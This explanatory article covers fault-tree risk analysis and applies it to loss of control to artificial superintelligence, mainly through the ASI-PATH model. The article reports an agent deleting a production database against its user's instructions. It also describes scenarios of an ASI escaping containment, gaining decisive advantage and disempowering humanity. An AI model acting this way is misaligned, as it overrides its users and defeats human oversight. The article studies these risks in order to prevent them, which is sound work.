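# Fault Trees and Pathway Models of Losing Control to Artificial Superintelligence

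## How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s, first for missiles and later for aircraft, nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Since 2016, researchers have also used them to study how an artificial superintelligence could take control from humanity. Since 2025, AI developers have set out similar pathways in their risk assessments.

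Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is significantly more capable than humans across a wide range of domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at chess. The worry is that a system better than people at research, planning, programming and persuasion might also be better at getting around the constraints people put on it.

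Recursive self-improvement is one way ASI might come about. An AI system designs a more capable AI system, the successor does that work better, and the cycle repeats. Researchers disagree about how fast this cycle would run and where it would level off, which affects how long people would have to notice a problem and respond.

### Events and gates

The analyst begins with the top event, the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree, and identifies what could directly cause it. Each cause becomes a new event to explain in the same way. The branches extend downwards until they reach basic events, which the analyst assigns probabilities and does not break down further. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tells analysts to look for the immediate cause at every step instead of skipping ahead to the root cause.

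The analyst chooses how far down to extend the tree. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's update of the manual, advises stopping at the highest level for which data exist, typically a whole component such as a high-pressure pump. Going further down often makes the result less certain, because the analyst then needs numbers for parts that nobody has tracked.

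Gates join the events. Under an AND gate, all of the lower events must happen for the upper one to happen, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Beginners often miss that the events under an AND gate jointly cause the event above it, whereas the events under an OR gate are more specific versions of it. For example, an OR gate might join "the valve is closed" to "closed by a hardware fault", "closed by human error" and "closed for testing" below it. Vesely and colleagues use this difference to check the drawing. If an event under an OR gate looks like a separate cause of the event above, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate and another condition that the outcome needs.

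Fault trees have two limits. Every event in a standard tree either happens or does not, so a pump running at half speed has to count as working or as failed. This makes gradual outcomes awkward to represent. A tree also covers only the faults that lead to its top event and that the analyst considers realistic. When a tree yields a probability of one in a billion or less, Stamatelatos and colleagues call the figure fictitious and take it as a sign that the analyst has missed more likely routes to the top event.

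### Putting numbers on the tree

The basic formulas assume that the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. For events with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ:

- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the OR formula, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each lower event does not happen, then subtracts the product from one. This works because the upper event fails to happen only if none of the lower events happens.

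In a simple example, a plant needs cooling water, and either of two pumps can supply it alone. Both pumps run on the same power supply. Over some fixed period, the power fails with probability 0.001 and each pump fails with probability 0.01.

```
Cooling is lost  (OR)
├── Power fails: 0.001
└── Both pumps fail  (AND)
    ├── Pump A fails: 0.01
    └── Pump B fails: 0.01
```

The AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the loss of both pumps. The OR gate then gives 1 − (0.999 × 0.9999) = 0.0010999 for the top event, or about 1 in 900.

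A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The example has two minimal cut sets: {power} and {pump A, pump B}. The set {power, pump A} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal, because a power failure alone ends the cooling.

Minimal cut sets are useful even before anyone has assigned probabilities. If a set has only one member, that single failure is enough to cause the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe such points as frequent weak links and the usual place to begin improvements. If a set consists of identical parts, one manufacturing defect might disable them all (a common cause). Minimal cut sets also let analysts compare trees with different shapes. "A and either B or C" has the same minimal cut sets as "A and B, or A and C", although the two are drawn differently,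 and there is no single correct tree for a problem. Large trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, so software often discards those with probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a trillion.

Most programs approximate the total probability of failure by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results. For the cooling example, this gives 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, while the exact value is 0.0010999. The difference is the probability that the power and both pumps all fail, which the sum counts twice.

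Vesely and colleagues put the error of this "rare event approximation" at about ten percent when each event has a probability below 0.1, and note that it always errs on the high side. That condition is too weak for a tree with many branches. Ten independent events at 0.09 each meet it, but their sum is 0.9, while the true probability that at least one occurs is 0.61. The NASA handbook adds a safer test, dropping the approximation once the sum exceeds 0.1. With larger inputs, the sum can exceed 1, which no probability can. Five independent events at 0.3 each add up to 1.5, while the correct figure is 0.83. Someone who thinks a safeguard has an even chance of failing therefore needs the full formula.

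Independence is the more fragile assumption. The general AND rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose that pump B fails one time in ten when pump A has already failed, perhaps because the same flood reaches both. The probability of losing both pumps rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the probability of losing the cooling rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0020. The second pump now gives much less protection than its own failure rate suggests, but the shape of the tree is unchanged. In the 1981 handbook, analysts therefore write the dependence into the event, as "B fails, given that A has failed".

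### Related diagrams

An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting from a trigger and following what happens next. It splits at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. If the trigger is the loss of cooling, the first split might be whether the emergency shutdown works and the second whether the containment building holds. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the steps before. If the shutdown system fails once in every hundred times it is needed, the path "cooling lost, shutdown fails" has a probability of about 0.000011. Analysts often use a fault tree to work out the probability at a split, so many studies contain both kinds of tree.

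A bow-tie diagram puts one event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It is in effect a fault tree joined to an event tree, usually simplified. Analysts mark safeguards on both sides, with those on the left meant to prevent the event and those on the right meant to limit the damage. Many bow-ties include no probabilities and are used to show where a safeguard is missing.

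A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probability under every combination of the variables pointing to it. It can represent the flood that threatens both pumps directly. It also allows reasoning backwards from effects to causes. Learning that pump A has failed raises the probability of a flood, and so the probability that pump B will fail too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They consider Bayesian networks attractive for AI because estimates can be revised as test results or incidents come in, but they note that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Even a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities.

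An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added decisions and a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person deciding. The plant's owner might use one to choose between adding a third pump and adding a second, independent power supply, each as reliable as the existing ones. If all failures are independent, the third pump lowers the probability of losing the cooling only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, while the second supply lowers it to about 0.0001. The owner could use the diagram to weigh those gains against the price of each option.

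### From missiles to reactors

Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the fault tree in 1962, according to Boeing, which later applied it to the Minuteman intercontinental missile. Ericson (1999) dates it to 1961 and credits H. Watson of Bell Labs, along with A. Mearns, who worked on the missile's launch control system for the US Air Force. In NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the agency's historian Tom Wellock describes fault trees as a tool that NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed by 1971 and that reactor engineers could then adopt. His account contradicts Jackson and colleagues, who place the origin in the nuclear industry.

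Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back, and found it unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this result discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale use of fault trees. It combined them with event trees to estimate the danger to the public from nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. He planned to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had commissioned the work, was persuaded but troubled by it, according to the American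 Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His unease had some basis, since a later review praised the method but criticized how confidently the study had presented its numbers.

### Why an unprecedented outcome is analysed by its parts

At the time of the study by Rasmussen's team, about 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States, and none had had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. The study's summary therefore describes the risks as "estimated, rather than measured". Superintelligence presents the same difficulty in a harder form.

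The most familiar way to find a probability is to count how often something happens in a long series of trials, but this tells us little about an accident that hasn't happened yet. The plants had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. Even if every reactor had melted down once a century on average, there would still have been a 13 percent chance of a record that clean. Pumps, valves and operators fail often enough for engineers to keep statistics on them, so a fault tree replaces the question of how likely the accident is with many questions about how likely these smaller failures are.

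No AI system has taken control from humanity, so the same reasoning applies to ASI, but only up to a point. Some of the parts can be tested on present systems, such as whether a monitor catches a model that breaks its instructions. Others have no record, such as how a system far more capable than any person would behave, so experts must use their judgement where the reactor engineers had a failure rate. Jackson and colleagues add that classical risk assessment relies on specifying most of the ways of failing in advance. Current AI systems already make this difficult because they work in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

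The list of parts may also be incomplete. The NRC historian writes that fault trees gave realistic odds of a meltdown only where there were enough data and engineers could imagine the important accident sequences, which he calls "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before". Both conditions are at least as hard to meet for superintelligence.

Even so, breaking the outcome into steps is useful without good numbers. Two people who put the chance of an AI takeover at 1 percent and 50 percent have little to discuss until they know which step they disagree about. One may doubt that an AI system would seek power, while the other expects that people would fail to shut it down in time. These are separate events in a fault tree, each with its own evidence and possible safeguards. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard a fault tree as primarily a qualitative model, which an analyst can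 then choose to quantify. For ASI, much of the value may lie in the qualitative model.

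## Choosing the outcome at the top of the tree

Before drawing any branches, the analyst has to decide what the top event is. This was straightforward for reactor engineers, since melted fuel is easy to recognise. Researchers on AI risk use at least seven different outcomes, and the choice among them can change the estimated probability several-fold. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gave a 40 percent chance that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. If he had made the trillion dollars of damage his top event, the same reasoning would have produced a probability two and a half times as high.

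### The definitions in use

Loss of control means, broadly, that humans can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop AI systems. A takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems seize power over humanity. In dispossession, humans lose their resources and their say in decisions to AI systems, which may seize them or gain them gradually. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

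In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) put a major global catastrophe caused by an ASI at the top of their fault tree. They give human extinction as an example and deliberately leave open what else would qualify. Carlsmith's outcome is the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity by 2070. He asks separately whether this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

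*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system plans to take it and each one does exactly what its owner asks. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. A state that relies on taxing its citizens' labour has a reason to educate them and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue can be less responsive, and the same might become true of a state that lives on taxes from AI companies. As firms and governments replace people with cheaper and faster AI systems, people lose both kinds of influence, until they can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes.

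The process could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. One objection is that voters would see this coming and have the state share out the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. That is a good reason to doubt that redistribution would be enough, but it doesn't show that citizens would lose control of the state. The argument also assumes that AI will replace human labour almost everywhere, which no earlier technology has done.

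Official definitions focus on whether people can still direct the AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), part of a series that governments commissioned, described systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That wording left it unclear whether a loss that people could reverse at enormous cost would count. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), includes such losses by covering cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition and adopts it for emergency planning.

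The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers duties concerning loss of control, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not specify how long the loss must last. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) tests this wording on a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The Code's definition, read literally, includes the incident because the user could not reliably direct the agent. Regaining control was simple, so the 2025 international definition excludes it. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

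They prefer to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They grade it by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Minor incidents are "deviations", which they do not count as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can be contained, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government risk assessment.

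Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a damage estimate. Eight of these were bounded and four ended in extinction. The scale is useful for sorting incidents, but there is little evidence for its boundaries. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so a brief disaster and a lasting one of equal cost look the same on their graph. They also left out human disempowerment, the outcome that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues, because it was too uncertain.

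Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study a much smaller outcome inside a single AI company. Control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI systems' changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. This is a different event from a global catastrophe, and it is easier to investigate because the company has logs, access rules and staff to interview. Carlucci and colleagues keep the developer's losses separate from society's because mixing them would blur the boundary of the system they study and make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

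Two test cases show how much these outcomes differ. In the first, an agent deletes a database against instructions, and its users then stop the agent. In the second, people stay wealthy but permanently lose their say in decisions, which AI systems make instead.

| Outcome | Deleted database | Wealthy but powerless humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum: global catastrophe caused by an ASI | No | Not by itself |
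| Carlsmith: permanent disempowerment through power-seeking AI | No | Only if AI systems sought that power against people's intentions |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | No | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues: bounded or strict loss of control | No, a deviation | Left out |
| Bengio and colleagues: loss that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse | No | Only if the systems operate outside anyone's control |
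| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on a literal reading | No, if people can still direct each model |
| Carlucci and colleagues: a developer's loss of control over its code | Only if people could not act in time to prevent serious harm | Outside the scope |

### Is losing control a catastrophe in itself?

Barrett and Baum assume that an ASI gaining decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination, is not in itself a catastrophe. In their model, a catastrophe follows only if the ASI then acts unsafely. They call this assumption contestable and do not endorse it. They use it because much of the discussion of superintelligence effectively makes it already, and because they consider it a reasonable starting point for analysis.

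The assumption has a large effect on the result. Suppose an ASI has a 20 percent chance of gaining decisive strategic advantage and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of acting unsafely. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if catastrophe requires unsafe actions, as Barrett and Baum assume, but 20 percent if the loss of control is already the catastrophe. The choice also affects which safeguards look worthwhile. Research that halves the chance of unsafe actions would lower the 10 percent figure to 5 percent but leave the 20 percent figure unchanged.

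One argument for the assumption is that an ASI could have a decisive strategic advantage and use it well. Barrett and Baum note that a good outcome might be as important as a catastrophe, partly because an ASI could help with other global risks. Including every powerful ASI in the top event would mean treating such an outcome as a disaster. Decisive strategic advantage is also only an ability, so a system that could dominate the world but always did as people asked would not be outside anyone's control in the sense the international reports use.

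Carlsmith considers whether sufficiently intelligent systems might converge on good goals, or whether the future they created might be valuable for other reasons, such as their own happiness. He finds the first idea weak, because a program built to lose at chess does not start playing to win as it becomes more intelligent, and intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. He puts the chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95 percent, so for him it hardly matters whether disempowerment or existential catastrophe is at the top of the tree.

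The strongest consideration against the assumption is that nobody could stop the ASI if its goals turned out to be bad or became bad later. Kulveit and colleagues add that even if living standards never fell, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends it chooses, which they consider an enormous loss. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose this knowingly instead of having it forced on them.

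These disagreements are about values, so a fault tree cannot settle them, but the analyst can avoid hiding them. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the ASI's decisive strategic advantage is a separate event just below the top, so an analyst who quantified the tree could report its probability alongside that of the top event. Readers who regard the loss of control as the catastrophe would then use the probability of decisive strategic advantage.

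### Duration, period and conditions

A usable definition of the top event must specify how long the loss of control has to last. "Permanent" is the hardest standard to apply, because nobody in the first years of a loss could know that it would never end. A minimum duration, such as ten years without being able to shut the systems down, is easier to check but would include losses from which humanity later recovered. Carlucci and colleagues count control as lost if it returns too late to prevent serious harm. Stix and colleagues score persistence by how hard it is to stop the harm from spreading, not by how long repairs would take, so a blackout that engineers end within an hour would score low even if the economy needed years to recover.

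The analyst must also choose a time period. A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a total risk of about 10 percent over ten years and about 39 percent over fifty. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he notes that a later date would raise his estimate.

The period matters even more when an outcome unfolds slowly. Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence (AGI) after it is developed, and die out as a result. He assigns 40 of those 50 percentage points to humanity losing control between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On this forecast, "humanity cedes control by 2040" has a probability of at least 40 percent, while "humanity is extinct by 2040"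 has a probability close to zero.

Finally, the analyst must state what the estimate takes as given. Suppose an expert sees a 40 percent chance that someone will build a superintelligent system by 2050, and a 25 percent risk of losing control by then if someone does. The 25 percent is a conditional probability, and the unconditional risk is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percent. A second expert who reports "10 percent" may mean the unconditional risk and agree with the first. But if the second expert means the risk given that someone builds the system, the same 40 percent chance makes the unconditional risk 4 percent.

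This multiplication leaves out any risk from systems short of superintelligence. The full formula is:

P(loss) = P(built) × P(loss given built) + P(not built) × P(loss given not built)

If weaker systems carried a 2 percent risk in cases where nobody builds a superintelligent one, the total would rise from 10 to 11.2 percent. The chance that a superintelligent system is built and the risk if it is must also refer to the same period. A system completed in 2049 would have only a year to cause a loss by 2050, so a 25 percent risk over the system's whole lifetime would be too high for this estimate.

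A company deciding whether to build the system needs the conditional figure, while a government planning for 2050 needs the unconditional one. The unconditional figure depends partly on the chance that someone builds the system, so it can change even if the system is as dangerous as before. If that chance rose from 40 to 80 percent, the unconditional risk would double from 10 to 20 percent.

Other conditions are easier to overlook. Carlucci and colleagues assume that the company already monitors its agents and restricts what they can do, so their analysis covers the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios. An estimate that relies on this assumption is conditional on it, even if the condition is unstated.

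### Signs of a badly chosen top event

One sign of a poorly defined outcome is that experts agree on the branches but not on the total. The same gates and the same probabilities, including the conditional ones, always give the same total. An expert who accepts them but gives a different total may believe in a route that the tree omits. Otherwise, the experts probably have different outcomes in mind, for instance because one of them counts a loss that people reverse after twenty years. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found that some experts considered loss of control implausible while others considered it likely. Some of that disagreement is surely real, but experts use so many definitions that it is hard to know how much.

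A top event can also be so broad that it has already happened. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. The definition in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, covers any AI system that deviates from its operators' rules. Such a broad definition may suit a law on reporting incidents, but it gives the top event a probability of 1.

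The opposite problem is choosing an outcome that nobody could confirm. A simple test is whether two historians in 2060, with complete records of the previous decades, would agree on whether the event had occurred. Gradual disempowerment is likely to fail this test unless the analyst adds a threshold. Stix and colleagues warn that even for the outcomes they cover, it may be hard to identify when people lost control. Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside partly because, they argue, the method assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

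The top event of a fault tree can be a state of affairs, such as "AI systems make most major corporate decisions in 2050", so that objection is only partly right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, along with the shares of national income that go to human labour and to AI. But they leave open where the critical thresholds lie, and no single measure would be enough. For example, workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. If their share fell to 10 percent, people might still hold power as voters and owners of capital, or they might hold very little. An analyst can try a strict cutoff and a lenient one, and check how much the total probability changes between them.

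## Drawing the tree: the ASI-PATH model

After choosing the top event, the analyst works out what could cause it. Barrett and Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, did this for a global catastrophe caused by an ASI. They released their fault tree, the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model or ASI-PATH, as a preprint in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017.

The ASI-PATH scenario begins with a seed AI, a human-built system that can start recursive self-improvement. Takeoff follows, a series of increasingly intelligent systems that ends in one or more ASIs. An ASI then gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

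### Six conditions

Two events must both happen for the top event to occur. Each needs three conditions, so every gate at this level is an AND gate.

```
An ASI causes a major global catastrophe  (AND)
├── An ASI gains decisive strategic advantage  (AND)
│   ├── 1. Superintelligence from takeoff is possible
│   ├── 2. People create a seed AI
│   └── 3. Containment fails
└── The ASI acts unsafely  (AND)
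    ├── 4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
    ├── 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe
    └── 6. Nothing deters the ASI
```

Some researchers doubt the first condition. Humans might never manage to build an AI as intelligent as they are, and such an AI might be unable to build a more intelligent one. The third condition covers limits on takeoff and restraints on the finished ASI.

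The fifth condition is included because a few writers have suggested that an AI might correct its own unsafe goals, since sufficiently intelligent minds could find it in their interest to cooperate. Others reply that almost any simple goal is dangerous in a powerful enough system. An AI whose only goal is to play better chess could take the world's resources to do it. The sixth condition holds unless someone deters the ASI by persuading it that causing a catastrophe is against its own interest. Bostrom argues that this would be impossible once the ASI had decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the sixth condition always holds, and deterrence offers no protection.

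At this level the tree has a single minimal cut set, which contains all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. In the cooling example, a power failure alone was enough. However, requiring all six conditions lowers the risk only if some of them are unlikely, and nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible.

The conditions also overlap. Barrett and Baum define a seed AI as one capable of becoming superintelligent, so nobody can create one unless the first condition holds. If an expert sees an 80 percent chance that superintelligence from takeoff is possible and a 40 percent chance that someone creates a seed AI, the probability of both is 40 percent, because the second event already includes the first. Multiplying the two figures to get 32 percent would count the same doubt twice. The 80 percent should instead be multiplied by the probability of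 a seed AI given that superintelligence is possible, which here is 50 percent. The same care applies to all six conditions. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) multiplies six such probabilities, using numbers meant mainly as an illustration.

### Kinds of seed AI

Below the second condition, the tree branches into different kinds of seed AI.

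```
People create a seed AI  (OR)
├── AI of novel design  (OR)
│   ├── Artificial general intelligence (AGI)  (OR)
│   │   ├── AGI from networks or organisations of AIs
│   │   └── Other AGI
│   ├── Self-improvement specialist
│   ├── Neuromorphic AI
│   └── Other novel design
├── Whole brain emulation  (AND)
│   ├── Scan a whole human brain in enough detail
│   ├── Translate the scan into a digital model
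│   └── Run the model as a simulation
└── Other seed AI
```

AGI here means an AI that is roughly human-level or better in all respects. People can program better AI systems, so an AGI could too. A self-improvement specialist is worse than people at most things but good at programming and AI research. Neuromorphic AI copies part of the human brain. It might reproduce human ways of thinking without human motivations, which could make its goals harder to keep safe.

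Whole brain emulation copies a brain in software. It may require fewer intellectual breakthroughs than a new design, since much of the work is building better scanners and computers. An emulated brain could improve itself by running on more or faster hardware, which a biological brain cannot easily do.

This branch has seven minimal cut sets. Six are single events, and the seventh consists of the three steps of whole brain emulation. Blocking any one of those steps is enough to stop an emulation, but people would have to block all seven cut sets to stop seed AI.

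Timing also matters, although a tree of yes-or-no events doesn't represent it. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that a seed AI built early would take off more slowly, because hardware and programming tools would be less advanced. A slower takeoff would be easier to contain. But building the AI early also leaves less time to work out how to make it safe. Delay could therefore make the third condition more likely and the fourth less likely.

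### Limits on takeoff and containment of an ASI

Containment can work at two stages. Takeoff limits keep a seed AI from improving itself to superintelligence, and superintelligence containment keeps an ASI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

```
Containment fails  (OR, or AND?)
├── Takeoff limits fail  (OR)
│   ├── Hard takeoff limits fail  (OR)
│   │   ├── Hardware quantity
│   │   ├── Hardware quality
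│   │   └── Software quality
│   └── Soft takeoff limits fail  (OR)
│       ├── Hardware quantity
│       ├── Hardware quality
│       └── Software quality
└── Superintelligence containment fails  (OR)
    ├── People create an ASI without containment
    └── The ASI escapes containment
```

A hard takeoff is too fast for people to intervene, while a soft takeoff gives them time to do so. Either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. For instance, a hard takeoff could occur if a seed AI found so much computing power already available that it could expand almost immediately. A soft takeoff through more hardware may be unlikely, because an AI that could obtain more hardware than its designers intended might be able to obtain much of the world's supply at once.

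Developers might create an ASI without any containment because they lack the means, think it would not work, or want the ASI to gain decisive strategic advantage. Grouping these reasons into one event keeps the tree simpler, but they call for different responses. Better containment technology would help developers who lack the means, but it would not stop those who want the ASI to gain that advantage.

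Barrett and Baum describe the gate at the top of this branch in two inconsistent ways. They write that containment fails "if takeoff limits fail or if superintelligence containment fails", which implies an OR gate. In the next sentence, they restate the condition with an "and", so that an ASI gains decisive strategic advantage if a seed AI takes off and the resulting ASI is not contained. Each of the eight basic events is a minimal cut set on its own if the gate is an OR. An AND gate instead gives twelve minimal cut sets, each pairing one of the six takeoff events with one of the two events that follow takeoff.

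Suppose that takeoff limits have a 50 percent chance of failing and that, if they do, superintelligence containment has a 40 percent chance of failing. The AND gate gives 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. The OR gate gives 50 percent, because containment counts as failed as soon as takeoff occurs, and an ASI can escape only if takeoff has produced one. If engineers halve the chance that superintelligence containment fails, the AND figure falls to 10 percent but the OR figure stays at 50, which implies that restraining a finished ASI would be pointless under the OR gate.

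The AND gate is almost certainly correct. Containment means any measure that keeps an AI from gaining decisive strategic advantage, so one measure that holds is enough. Baum and colleagues also describe containment as working either by limiting self-improvement or by stopping the ASI from gaining the advantage. If either is sufficient, containment fails only when both fail. The confusion probably arises because the tree describes failure, so "either safeguard can save us" has to become "both safeguards must fail", and it is easy to keep the "or" by mistake.

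### Attempts to give the ASI safe goals

Barrett and Baum call their treatment of goal safety exploratory because researchers did not agree on what goal safety would require. They divide human attempts to make an AI's goals safe into three approaches. Supporters of mathematical proof want designers to build safety measures into the seed AI and prove them correct before launch, for example by proving that the AI's goals will stay the same as it improves itself. A proof could give high confidence, though not certainty, but the work might delay the launch.

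Other researchers would skip the proofs and train the AI during takeoff with rewards and punishments, somewhat as parents do with children. This works only in a soft takeoff, because a hard one leaves no time for training. This approach would allow an earlier launch, which might matter to a project racing competitors. Critics fear that designers would wrongly expect the AI's goals to stay safe outside its training environment. The remaining line covers any other approach.

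Each line can fail in five ways:

- No attempt: nobody tries this approach.
- Theory failure: the idea is flawed, for instance because the designers chose a goal that turns out to be dangerous.
- Implementation failure: the idea is sound, but a coding error or hardware fault spoils it.
- Adversary failure: a rogue employee, a competitor, a misguided authority or another AI interferes.
- Other failure.

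Each of these can happen before takeoff or during it, so the branch has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic events.

The three lines have to meet at an AND gate, because one successful attempt would make the goals safe. An OR gate would make failure certain, since a project that relies on training without proofs would count as failing just because it had not attempted proofs.

Each line fails if any one of ten events occurs, so the AND gate joining the three lines produces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal cut sets. The AND gate makes the branch look safer than it is, because a single project can follow only one of the lines as they are defined, and the other two are not backups. If each line fails half the time when tried, multiplying gives a 12.5 percent chance that all three fail, but a project that tries one of them faces a 50 percent chance of failure.

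With the AND gate for containment, the whole tree has 50 basic events and 7 × 12 × 1,000 = 84,000 minimal cut sets. Many of these sets make little sense as scenarios. For example, some combine a hard takeoff with a flaw in the theory of training during takeoff, although a hard takeoff would rule out that training.

### When the gate itself is uncertain

Barrett and Baum also break down goal safety by the measures people could take. Before takeoff, designers could give the seed AI goals that will be safe in the finished ASI, make those goals stable, make the AI open to further training, or build in some other measure. People could also act during takeoff. They expect no human measure to work after takeoff, since the ASI would presumably be beyond human influence.

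Two gates in this version are labeled "AND/OR?" because it is unclear which kind is correct. One joins the four built-in measures, and the other joins the built-in measures to those taken during takeoff. With an AND gate, one successful measure is enough for safety, while with an OR gate every measure must succeed.

Suppose each of the four built-in measures has a 30 percent chance of failing, the measures during takeoff together have the same chance, and all five failures are independent.

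| Gate between built-in measures and measures during takeoff | Gate among the four built-in measures | What safety requires | Probability that goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | Any one of the five | 0.2% |
| AND | OR | All four built-in measures, or those during takeoff | 23% |
| OR | AND | One built-in measure and those during takeoff | 31% |
| OR | OR | All five | 83% |

The same inputs give results that differ by a factor of more than 300, depending on the gates. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates, as an analyst might for an uncertain number. Weighting the combinations equally would give 34 percent, but reporting only that average would hide that the result depends almost entirely on the tree's structure.

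The true structure may combine AND and OR gates. In two of the paper's examples, safe goals may be useless if they are not also stable, and an AI open to training may not need safe or stable goals at the start, because people can adjust them. Together, these suggest two ways to succeed: goals that are both safe and stable, or openness combined with training that works. With the same 30 percent failure rates, each way fails with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and both fail with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or 26 percent. An analyst can draw this with ordinary gates, but only after deciding which measures depend on one another and which can replace one another.

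### Where people could intervene

Barrett and Baum combine the fault tree with an influence diagram. They add five decisions and draw arrows from each to the events it is meant to make less likely.

| Intervention | What it is meant to influence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards that assess ASI projects | All nine events under seed AI, and the creation of an ASI without containment | Boards may misjudge a project, lack authority abroad or miss secret work |
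| Encouraging safety research | All 30 events under goal safety | Funders must know which research lowers the risk |
| Enhancing human capabilities | The three soft takeoff events | The technology may come too late, and enhanced humans could build an unsafe ASI |
| Confinement built into the AI system | Escape from containment | Even well-designed confinement may not hold some ASIs |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape from containment | The enforcing AIs must be both willing and able to stop the others |

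Each decision has a separate arrow to every event it influences, because its effect can differ between events. The model has 45 such effects to estimate. Review boards, for example, might work well for neuromorphic AI, which could require large dedicated projects, but do little about an AGI that emerged from networks already in use. Encouraging safety research might easily persuade developers to attempt a proof before launch, but it could hardly repair a flawed theory of training once takeoff had begun.

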